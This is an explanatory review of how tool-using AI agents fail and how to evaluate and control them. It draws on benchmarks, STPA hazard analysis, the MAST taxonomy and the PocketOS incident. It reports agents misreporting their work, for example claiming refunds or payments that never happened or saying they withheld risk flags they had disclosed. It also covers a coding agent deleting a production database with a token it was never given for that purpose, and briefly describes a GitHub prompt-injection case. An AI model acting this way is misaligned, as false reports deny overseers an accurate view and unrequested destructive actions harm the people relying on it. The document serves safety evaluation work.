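# Evaluating interaction failures and controllability in tool-using AI agents

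## How agents are built from parts, and what scoring the final answer misses

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps and uses other programs to do so, for example to search a database, edit a file or make a payment. The model itself only takes in text and produces text, so other software has to turn some of its output into actions and return the results. People are usually involved too, setting the task or approving the riskier steps.

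The term "agent" has no settled definition. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of over 40 experts at the Brookings Institution. Some accounts defined agents by tool use, others by the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others by continual learning. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues suggest treating agency as a matter of degree and looking at what a given system can do. For testing, it matters more that an agent is a combination of parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and the software around it working together. An agent system is the whole combination, including the people who can approve or stop its actions, and a component is any part of it that an engineer could replace separately.

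### The parts and the loop

Take an online shop with a customer-service agent. A customer bought headphones as a present and had them delivered to a friend. They arrived broken, and she writes to ask for her $80 back. The agent system that handles her request has these components:

- the model, which reads text and produces text;
- the harness, the software that passes the model its context, carries out its tool calls and returns the results;
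- three tools: an order lookup, a refund function and an email function;
- a memory, here a file with the shop's refund policy and notes on earlier conversations;
- a supervisor, who must accept any refund above a set limit before the harness carries it out.

The harness first assembles the context, which consists of the shop's instructions, the policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here the order lookup and an order number. The harness runs the lookup and adds the record to the context. The model uses this longer context to produce a call to the refund function for $80, and then a call to the email function with a recipient, a subject and a body. When the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call ("Your refund of $80 is on its way"), the harness shows it to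 the customer and the run ends. Engineers call this alternation of reasoning, tool call and result a ReAct loop.

The lookup only reads data, but the refund and the email each have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent system. The trace is the ordered record of everything in the run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and messages between components.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) formalizes the loop as a partially observed controlled process. The environment starts in a state s₀, and the model receives an observation o₀ of it. At each step t, the model produces some intermediate reasoning and an action aₜ, which is either a tool call or a decision to finish. A tool call moves the environment to a new state sₜ and returns a new observation oₜ. The run ends with a reply y, which may be empty. Partial observation matters because oₜ may not show everything in sₜ. For example, the email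 tool returns "sent" but doesn't show whose inbox the message reached.

### Answer, state and trace

An evaluator can score an agent's final answer, the final state of the environment, or the trace. The final answer is the text the customer reads at the end, and it may not match the final state. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The trace covers the whole run.

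An agent's final answer often disagrees with the state it leaves behind. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs of eight model families on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose scoring program compares the final state with the correct one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming success, such as one reporting a refund that was not in the database. The share was about 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani treats the idea that this check explains the difference as a hypothesis, since only telecom had one. The labels came from pattern-matching on the closing message, and human readers agreed with them in 91.5% of a 200-run sample.

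Checking the database solves this problem but can miss another kind of failure. Suppose the order record has a "contact email" field that the warehouse uses for delivery notices, so for a present it holds the friend's address. The model copies that address into the email call, and the friend receives a message with the buyer's home address, the price and the last digits of the buyer's card. The buyer then writes that she has had no confirmation, and the model sends a second email to the right address. Both the answer and the state pass, because the refund is in the database, the buyer has her confirmation and the final reply is true, but a customer's data has gone to the wrong person. The lookup returned the field it was designed to return, and the email tool delivered to the address it received. This is an interaction failure, which arises from how components fit together and can't be found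 by testing each component alone.

Errors like this are common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists wrong arguments, such as the wrong email recipient, as the most common way agents go wrong while carrying out an otherwise reasonable plan.

Widening the state check to cover the outbox would catch the stray email, but the check would still miss a good deal. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses a formal model that divides an agent's actions into reads, writes and communications, and only writes change the state of the environment. The check would therefore miss a needless look at a customer's payment history, or a chat message that discloses an internal note, because neither changes the database.

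Cao and colleagues measured how much this matters on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with three models as agents and four attempts at each task. They multiplied the benchmark's own success score U by six further scores, all either 1 or 0, so a single violation makes the product 0. Four of the six concern integrity: whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, its statements about the policy were accurate, the actions it claimed matched those it executed, and the data it reported came from what the tools had returned. The other two concern whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her questions.

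| Agent model | Retail: success | Retail: success without violation | Airline: success | Airline: success without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation, and in retail the second and third models swapped places. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers manually checked all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94–95% of them, but checking flagged cases cannot reveal violations that the judge missed. More importantly, the product gives a misquoted fare rule the same weight as a forbidden refund, so the percentages do not measure how often agents caused harm. The manual review also found faults in the benchmark, including runs that passed only because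 the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

A trace also shows whether an agent had grounds for what it did. The benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores whether the evidence established before a state-changing action supports that action, even when the outcome is correct. In the shop, an agent that issued a refund without checking the order date would fail such a test, even if the order turned out to be recent enough. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, found a similar problem in a data analysis system with a planner agent, a database agent and a Python agent. When asked whether mean rental prices differed significantly between New York's boroughs, the system retrieved the means and standard deviations but not the number of listings. It then ran its statistical test with an invented sample size of five, the number of boroughs. All the code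 ran without error. To catch such failures, they required each answer to pass two checks, one by a program that checks the numbers and one by a majority of three language-model judges that read the trace for a valid method.

Scoring the trace can still miss failures, because someone has to anticipate a hazard before writing a check for it. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative evaluation for a refund agent that combines a state check (ticket resolved, refund processed) with a list of required tool calls: verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, and send a confirmation. The list caps the amount but doesn't restrict who receives the confirmation. The run with the stray email would therefore pass, unless the model that grades the conversation for tone and clarity happened to flag the address.

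### The Singapore and Korea joint test

The fullest evidence on leaks of this sort comes from a joint exercise by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, published in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) tested three unnamed models as agents on 12 routine office and service tasks, such as onboarding an employee, answering a delivery query or booking a flight. The tasks involved no attackers, but the agent would come across sensitive material while doing them. Each institute built its own test software and ran every model ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and judged the traces against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some on correctness and others on data handling. For criteria about emails, the judge checked the arguments of the email call rather than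 the agent's account of what it had sent.

The agents met most individual criteria, with rates of 74–94% for correctness and 80–100% for safety, depending on the model, the task set and the institute. Far fewer runs met every criterion of both kinds, only 16.7–58.3% in Singapore's runs and 15.0–35.0% in Korea's. This measure is strict, since a run fails if it misses one criterion out of a dozen. The delivery task shows the difference between correctness and safety more clearly. In it, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all ten attempts but never met every safety criterion. The third model met every safety criterion and 96.7% of the correctness criteria. Korea's runs, which used separately built software, showed the same split.

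Another task is similar to the refund example. The customer's record carried an internal risk flag, and the policy required the agent to pass the case to a supervisor without disclosing the flag. In one trace, the model stated this rule correctly in its reasoning, but the message to the customer listed her risk level, her watchlist status and the concerns about her past refunds. The agent then wrote in its closing report that it had informed her "without revealing internal risk flags", so an evaluator who saw only that report would have passed the run.

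In other traces, too, what agents reported did not match what they had done. One agent wrote in a welcome email that a handbook was attached, but the email call had no attachment. In the flight task, an agent clicked the payment button and, without checking the page that followed, reported a completed payment and entered two "confirmed" flights in a calendar. In several onboarding runs, agents guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up, and sent the message to a domain that was not the company's.

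Baek and colleagues did not score final answers separately, so we cannot tell from their results how often an evaluator who read only the last message would have missed a leak. The results do establish that an agent can finish a task and still mishandle its data, and the traces show how a final message can hide the mishandling. The exact rates are less certain. On the Singapore-written tasks, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs on one institute's software and 35.0% on the other's. The simulated user also sometimes invented facts, and once a complete flight confirmation.

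Studies differ on how reliable judge models are. In the joint test, human reviewers of a 10% sample agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Advani, by contrast, tried five judge models and found none that could reliably tell false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results probably differ partly because the judges were asked different questions. Baek and colleagues asked about narrow facts, such as whether any email contained an API key, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task was complete, and confident closing language misled them. The studies also used different measures. When most criteria are met, as they were in the joint test, a judge can reach high agreement while missing many of the rare failures.

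### Control during the run

Scoring a trace happens after the run, when the friend already has the buyer's card digits. Controllability is how far people can halt, pause or redirect a running system in time to change its effects. Interruptibility is the part that concerns halting. It means that a stopped run has no further effects, so if a supervisor stops it after the refund, no email goes out. Steering means changing a run's goal or limits while it continues, such as by telling the agent to offer a replacement instead of a refund. Tabassi and colleagues list preserving such control as an open research problem, because agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

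OpenAI set out several of these requirements separately as early as 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices for those who build, deploy and use agents:

- evaluating whether the system suits the task;
- limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them;
- setting cautious default behaviour;
- legibility, which means making the agent's actions and reasoning visible to the user;
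- automatic monitoring by a second AI system;
- attributability;
- interruptibility.

Their definition of legibility includes a ledger of the agent's actions. They warn against relying on a model's written reasoning alone, since models do not always use the reasoning they write down. They define attributability narrowly, as tracing harm to the person on whose behalf the agent acted, perhaps through a unique identifier for each running agent. This would trace the misdirected email to the shop, but not to the "contact email" field, which is what an engineer looking for the fault would need to find.

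Shavit and colleagues say that a user should always be able to shut an agent down or block one kind of action, for example by revoking its access to payments. The same should hold for any other agents it has started. They also note that stopping an agent can leave a task half done, and they suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance. For example, if an agent is halted after sending two of five meeting invitations, two people will expect a meeting that may never take place, and a script prepared beforehand could notify them.

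## What an interaction failure is

An interaction failure, such as the refund agent's stray email, arises from how components work together and does not appear when any component is tested alone. To confirm one, an engineer first identifies the unwanted outcome, which here is a customer's data reaching someone else's inbox. The engineer then gives each component the inputs it had in the run and checks whether it behaves as it should. If every component passes but the combination still produces the outcome, it is an interaction failure.

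Small changes to the example turn it into something else:

- If the email tool delivers to an old address although the call names the new one, the shop has a component fault. A test of the email tool would reveal it.
- If the order record labels the address "delivery recipient" and the model still sends the buyer's confirmation there, that is a model error. The model would make the same mistake if an engineer gave it that record and nothing else.
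- If someone types an instruction into the gift message telling the agent to copy him on every confirmation, that is an attack.

An attack may exploit the same gap between components as an accident, but in an attack someone chooses the input to cause harm. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so a low failure rate in tests on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that an agent will resist attack.

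Model errors are harder to separate from interaction failures. An email tool can be checked against its specification, but a model can be checked only against its instructions and whatever else is in its context. If the shop's instructions had said "confirm the customer's address before sending personal data", copying the address would have broken an instruction and counted as a model error. A workable rule is to call a failure a model error if something in the context ruled the action out, and an interaction failure if nothing did. Under this rule, however, a shop with vague instructions will record fewer model errors.

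### Accidents in which no part is broken

The idea comes from safety engineering, particularly the accident model of Nancy Leveson at MIT. Engineers traditionally judged a machine's safety by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops between them. Electromechanical machines met these conditions closely enough, but software-heavy systems often don't.

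One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that slowed its descent with engines. Its software had to shut the engines down when sensors in the legs signalled a landing, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. To spread the processor's load, the software engineers had the program start early, so a false signal shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In another, a car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks came.

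Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the process's state. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. In his teaching slides, Thomas (2024) says that the lander's computer disabled the thrusters in the air because its process model showed the spacecraft on the ground.

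STAMP covers broken parts as well as interaction failures. Its central claim is that accidents can come from unsafe interactions and inadequate control even when nothing is broken. The examples establish this, but they can't show how common such accidents are. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) states that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin this way, but the handbook gives individual cases and doesn't report how frequent they are. Even if such accidents are rare, checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, a conclusion that *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws for AI systems.

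### Hazard analysis of the refund agent

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson and Thomas's method based on STAMP. It has four steps, and an engineer can start it before the system is built.

The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. For the refund agent, these might be that a customer's personal data reaches an outsider, that the shop pays money it doesn't owe, or that a customer doesn't receive money she is owed. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. "The system sends personal data to an address that doesn't belong to the customer" is a hazard, even though the friend might delete the message unread. "The model misreads a field" describes a cause within one component, so it doesn't count as a hazard. Starting from one such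 cause makes it easy to overlook others.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. In this case, the system must send personal data only to the customer's own address. Another constraint covers what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, the shop must detect the stray email and warn the customer.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. The supervisor is at the top, then the model and its harness, then the tools, with the order database and outgoing mail at the bottom. The drawing already shows two gaps. The supervisor must approve large refunds but has no control over emails, and the model gets no feedback on who received an email.

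The third step examines each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four types, applied here to the agent's email call and to the supervisor's permission for refunds above the limit:

| Type of unsafe control action | Email call | Supervisor's permission |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The refund goes through, but the customer hears nothing | A valid refund waits and nobody decides |
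| An unsafe action is given | The email goes to another person's address | The supervisor accepts a refund the shop doesn't owe |
| The action comes too early or too late | The email confirms a refund that later fails | Permission arrives after the shop has paid by other means |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, since one email has no duration | Permission for one refund stays open for later ones |

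In the fourth step, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario for the stray email, the process model wrongly identifies the delivery contact as the buyer's own address, and no feedback corrects the mistake. The analyst can now make the general constraint specific: the harness must reject any confirmation whose recipient differs from the address in the buyer's account. The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the action was right but a later component didn't carry it out, such as a mail server that forwards messages to an old account.

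According to Leveson and Thomas, every comparison with older methods found that STPA identified all the accident scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because they refer readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons without giving the results, and Leveson developed the underlying model. Tetteh and colleagues, who also favour the method, call it tedious and see its cost as the main obstacle. Their tool uses language models to fill in a slot for every combination of controller, action and type, and it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. They warn that such a tool can cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test.

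### Turning the analysis into rules for an agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to tool-using agents in January 2026. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using tools to list events, update events and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, disclosing the reason. As in the refund example, there is no attacker, and reading events and sending emails are ordinary uses of the tools.

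Doshi and colleagues start their version of the analysis by listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each person values, and defining a violation of each value as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a late update is also a loss. They then ask which behaviour could lead to each loss and write requirements for the losses that matter. They don't work through the four types of unsafe control action, which makes their version quicker but less systematic than the handbook's.

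A requirement such as "do not include private information" is still only a sentence that a model may or may not follow. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite their two requirements as rules that a program can check:

- Event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private with respect to its recipient.
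- After every update to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block some sequences of calls, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and ask the user about the uncertain ones. These checks depend on which data are private, so Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their outputs. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

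The evidence so far comes from a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searched every possible run of the model up to a set length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data into an email when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. Useful runs, such as moving a meeting and notifying people, were still possible under the rules. Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on a running agent.

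The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In the shop, the order lookup would have to label the contact address as the friend's, but the problem arose because nobody had recorded that it was. The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks emails once the agent has listed events. The agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so if the block lasted for the rest of the run, the agent couldn't send the notices that the second rule requires.

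### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages reservations and payments for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account, published the next day, before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is Railway's account, published after the recovery.

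The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to. It looked for an API token, a key that lets programs give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the volume with a single command to Railway's API. The volume held production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

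Several components contributed:

- The model produced a destructive command that nobody had requested and did not check which environment the volume served.
- Cursor's harness ran the command without waiting for approval. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against such commands.
- PocketOS had stored the token where the agent could read it. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes.
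- The token gave access to everything in the account.
- Railway's API deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation and no way to undo the command. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard, the web interface for people, had a 48-hour undo window.
- The deletion extended to the volume's backups, so PocketOS could no longer see them.

The two accounts disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to as little as a single environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also writes that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data and that, according to Railway documentation he quotes, wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another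 site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable in the interface.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy of its database. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups too.

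There is a good case for calling this a model error, because the task didn't require a deletion, the project's rules prohibited guessing, and there would have been no loss without the command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced its action. One of the rules it said it had broken was about destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and so did not strictly cover a storage volume. Still, the command shows that the model acted without a request.

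The case for a system failure is that the same command would have done much less harm in a different arrangement. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the interfaces it uses have to enforce the limits. To weigh the two views, it helps to ask which single change would have prevented the loss:

- If the model had stopped to ask, nothing would have happened. But this safeguard has to work on every run, and it had just failed.
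- A token limited to one environment might not have helped. If the domains that Crane managed belonged to production, the token needed access to production anyway. A token limited to domain operations would have blocked the deletion, but Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work rather than in which operations they allow.
- A confirmation step in the API would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it by itself. Crane suggests a text message or an email to a person.
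- A 48-hour undo window would not have stopped the deletion, and PocketOS would still have gone offline for a while. But Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he could have reversed the deletion almost at once.

The undo window is the strongest candidate because it would have worked regardless of what the agent did or what access the token gave. But it works only for effects that someone can still reverse, so it would not have recalled the shop's stray email.

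The loss would not have happened without the model's command, but the command was not its only cause, because other changes could also have prevented it. The incident contains two failures. The unrequested deletion is a model error, and testing the model with a harmless imitation of Railway's API could have revealed it. The loss of production data during a staging task is an interaction failure, because it also required the token, the immediate deletion and the effect on the backups. Railway's API followed its specification, which was to run any command that came with a valid token. Deployment programs had long relied on commands running at once, so the API's missing undo was not clearly a flaw by itself, even though the dashboard had one. The missing undo became so harmful when an agent could reach the API with a token meant for something else.

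### The MAST taxonomy

One incident can't show which failures are common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in systems made of several agents, such as a simulated software company with a programmer, a reviewer and a chief executive. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

Six experts built it by reading 150 traces from five frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts started without a list of failures, labelled what they saw, compared the labels across systems and continued until new traces produced no new kinds of failure. Social scientists call this procedure grounded theory. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's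 kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's model o1 label a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The model agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77, so the counts below come from a reasonably good but imperfect labeller. The shares add up to about 100%, so they give each failure type's share of the labels, not the share of runs it affected. The last column applies the definition of an interaction failure by recording whether testing a single component alone would reveal the problem.

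| Failure mode | Share | Would one component show it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Usually |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Usually |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Sometimes |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Rarely |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Sometimes |
| *Misalignment between agents* | | |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Sometimes |
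| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Sometimes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Usually |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Rarely |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Sometimes |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Usually |
| *Task verification* | | |
| Ending too early | 6.2% | Sometimes |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Rarely |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Usually |

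Cemri and colleagues give an example in which withholding information is clearly an interaction failure. A phone agent knew the required username format but didn't share it, and the supervising agent didn't ask, so repeated logins failed. Incomplete verification often arises in a similar way. ChatDev, a simulated software company, wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, but no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Incorrect verification is different because an engineer can give the verifier a program with a known bug and see whether the program passes.

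On this reading, about 12% of the labels are for modes that usually need more than one component, 43% are for modes that one component can usually show alone, and 45% could be either. MAST's category names don't reliably indicate which modes need more than one component. MAST puts acting against one's own reasoning under misalignment between agents, but a single agent can do it. It puts the loss of conversation history under system design, although this typically happens when the harness cuts text that the model still needs. MAST sorts failures mainly by what a reader can see in the trace. Cemri and colleagues note that similar symptoms can have different causes, and they did not test the agents separately.

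Their data do give good evidence that failures can depend on the combination of model and system. They ran the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in ChatDev and in MetaGPT, a similar system, with 100 programming runs in each. The labeller found that agents didn't recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs but only 3 MetaGPT runs. With a weaker model, CodeLlama, the counts were 97 and 76, and testing either model alone would not have predicted these differences between the systems.

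Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of two systems while keeping the model the same. On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer role instructions, and to 40.6% when the process could end only after one agent confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. These gains amount to only three and five more tasks, respectively. In a system for mathematics problems, a new division of roles helped significantly with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4. These results support Cemri and colleagues' view that better design can prevent some failures without a better model, but they don't show how many.

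A label also doesn't indicate how much a failure mattered. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a different system and found a much wider gap, with incorrect verification in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed runs when the model was Gemini 3 Flash. Cemri and colleagues also call withholding information and not recognising when to stop critical failures, because those labels appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of about 30 runs per system, in which case each of these two labels would rest on only one or two runs per system.

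The shares will not carry over to other systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, and about a quarter of the traces come from Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, which failed more often than the other models. An earlier version of MAST, based on just over 200 traces, had different shares, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes.

The list of modes also has gaps. Cemri and colleagues define failure as not achieving the task's objectives, and none of the 14 modes covers harm outside the task, such as the shop's stray email or the deleted PocketOS volume. MAST is also based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information, and it finds failures that MAST doesn't include, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the capability it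 needs.

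## Provoking failures where the model meets its tools

Taxonomies such as MAST sort failures that have already happened. Engineers can learn more about the causes by provoking failures. They run an agent on a task, run it again with one change at a boundary between components, and compare the results. In the shop, they could replace the refund function's usual reply to the model with a timeout. If everything else stays the same, a consistent difference between the runs comes from that change. When the change is an error, engineers call the method fault injection.

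### Disturbing one thing at a time

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to four kinds of input an agent receives: the user's request, written procedures, context from earlier work and tool descriptions. Information in each can be missing, irrelevant or wrong, which gives 12 kinds of disturbance. For the refund agent, a tester might delete the order number from the customer's message, add an irrelevant policy on gift cards, or misdescribe the refund function.

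Xu and colleagues applied all 12 changes to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, and to 25 from Toolathlon, which covers everyday software. One language model wrote the changes. Another checked that each change affected only one thing, left the goal alone and still allowed a solution. Without this check, a run might fail only because the task had become impossible.

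All ten models did worse when disturbed. Average scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, relative to the undisturbed scores. A high undisturbed score did not guarantee a small drop. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest undisturbed score (88.0) but fell the most (to 47.0), while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6.

Xu and colleagues also compared changes to the tool descriptions given to the model Hunyuan-3-High. Success fell by 21 percentage points when they made a description false, but by only about 5 when they removed a tool or advertised one that didn't exist. Each group had only about 20 runs, so these drops are net losses of four runs and one run. Their explanation is still plausible: a call to a missing tool produces an error message, but a false description doesn't.

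Agents also vary from run to run, and Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task only once. They read 30 traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after completing the undisturbed one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In some of the 30 cases, the model might have failed a second undisturbed attempt, so the disturbance may not have caused every failure. Running both versions several times would separate the effect of the disturbance from chance.

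It also helps if every agent faces the same fault. *When Tools Fail* (2026) gives each task a fixed false response. If an agent can choose among several tools for a step, the test software attaches the false response to whichever tool the agent calls, so no agent avoids it by luck.

### ToolRobustBench, stage by stage

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) narrow the test to a single tool call. They wrote 40 simulated tools with fixed outputs, used 16 of them, and tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 15,456 task instances. The models succeeded on 97.9% of the undisturbed instances. The table shows their results with a disturbance at each of four points, averaged over light, medium and heavy versions of each disturbance.

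| What changes | Example in the shop | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | The refund function has an obscure name and resembles the store-credit function | 91.8% |
| The user's request | The customer asks for a refund, then mentions an exchange | 77.3% |
| The tool's output | The order record comes back without the price | 45.5% |
| Feedback about execution | The refund times out and its status is unclear | 68.8% |

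To score a run, a program checks in a fixed order whether the model called a tool, used a valid format, chose the right tool, supplied every argument with the right value, and interpreted the result correctly. The symptom it finds may come from an earlier mistake. If the model confuses the refund function with the store-credit function, it will also fill in the wrong arguments. Zheng and colleagues call this a cascade. For each kind of disturbance, the program has a list of symptoms that can appear at later stages. If the observed symptom is on the list, the program attributes it to the earliest stage that fits.

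The symptom and the source differed in 35% of failures after changes to tool names and descriptions, but in only 0.3% after changes to a tool's output. Errors of the second kind mostly arose when the model read the result.

The procedure is repeatable and needs no model judge, but it builds in Zheng and colleagues' expectations about where each disturbance should do harm. This matters most for execution feedback, where the program labeled the source as a runtime failure in 97.6% of cases, even though the symptom differed from the source in 63.8%. So in at least 61% of these cases, the program assigned the expected source label despite a different symptom. Human reviewers agreed with the program's source labels in 81% of the 86 records they could compare.

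Zheng and colleagues also examined 98 failures to see whether correcting the output at the attributed stage would fix the final result. It would in 71 (72%). But 48 of the 98 contained only one error, so correcting it was bound to work, and 22 contained several independent errors, so correcting one was never enough. Only the other 28 test the backtracking, and the correction worked in 23 of those. The check seems to use the scoring labels rather than new runs, so it doesn't show what a model would have done after the correction.

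They reran GPT-5.4 mini with two changes to its input. Adding readable names beside obscure tool names raised its success from 21 to 30 out of 30, although this largely undid the disturbance. On disturbed requests, where the program had traced failures to the choice of tool, they told the model to reason carefully about arguments, and success stayed at 21 out of 30. This is consistent with tool choice being the cause, but an ineffective instruction would have had the same result.

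The hardest disturbance removed information from the tool's output, and the models succeeded on only 14.2% of those instances. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 27.8%. A human reviewer examined 60 instances and judged the answers at least partly recoverable in 41 (68.3%).

These two figures overstate the gap, because the reviewer only had to judge whether an answer was at least partly recoverable, while the model had to produce the exact answer. The light cases give clearer evidence of a gap. The reviewer judged all 20 light cases in the sample at least partly recoverable, but even together, the seven models solved only 23 of the 48 they attempted. The reviewer found 13 of the 20 heavy cases unrecoverable. A model that reported the missing data in those cases would have behaved well but still failed, because success required the original answer.

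### When a failed tool leads to an invented answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, score an admission of failure separately from a false answer. They gave agents 30 tasks in an isolated environment with real files, a database and a local web server. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed. The researchers injected nine types of fault and ran four agents three times in each condition, for 2,100 runs with a fault. The agents used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

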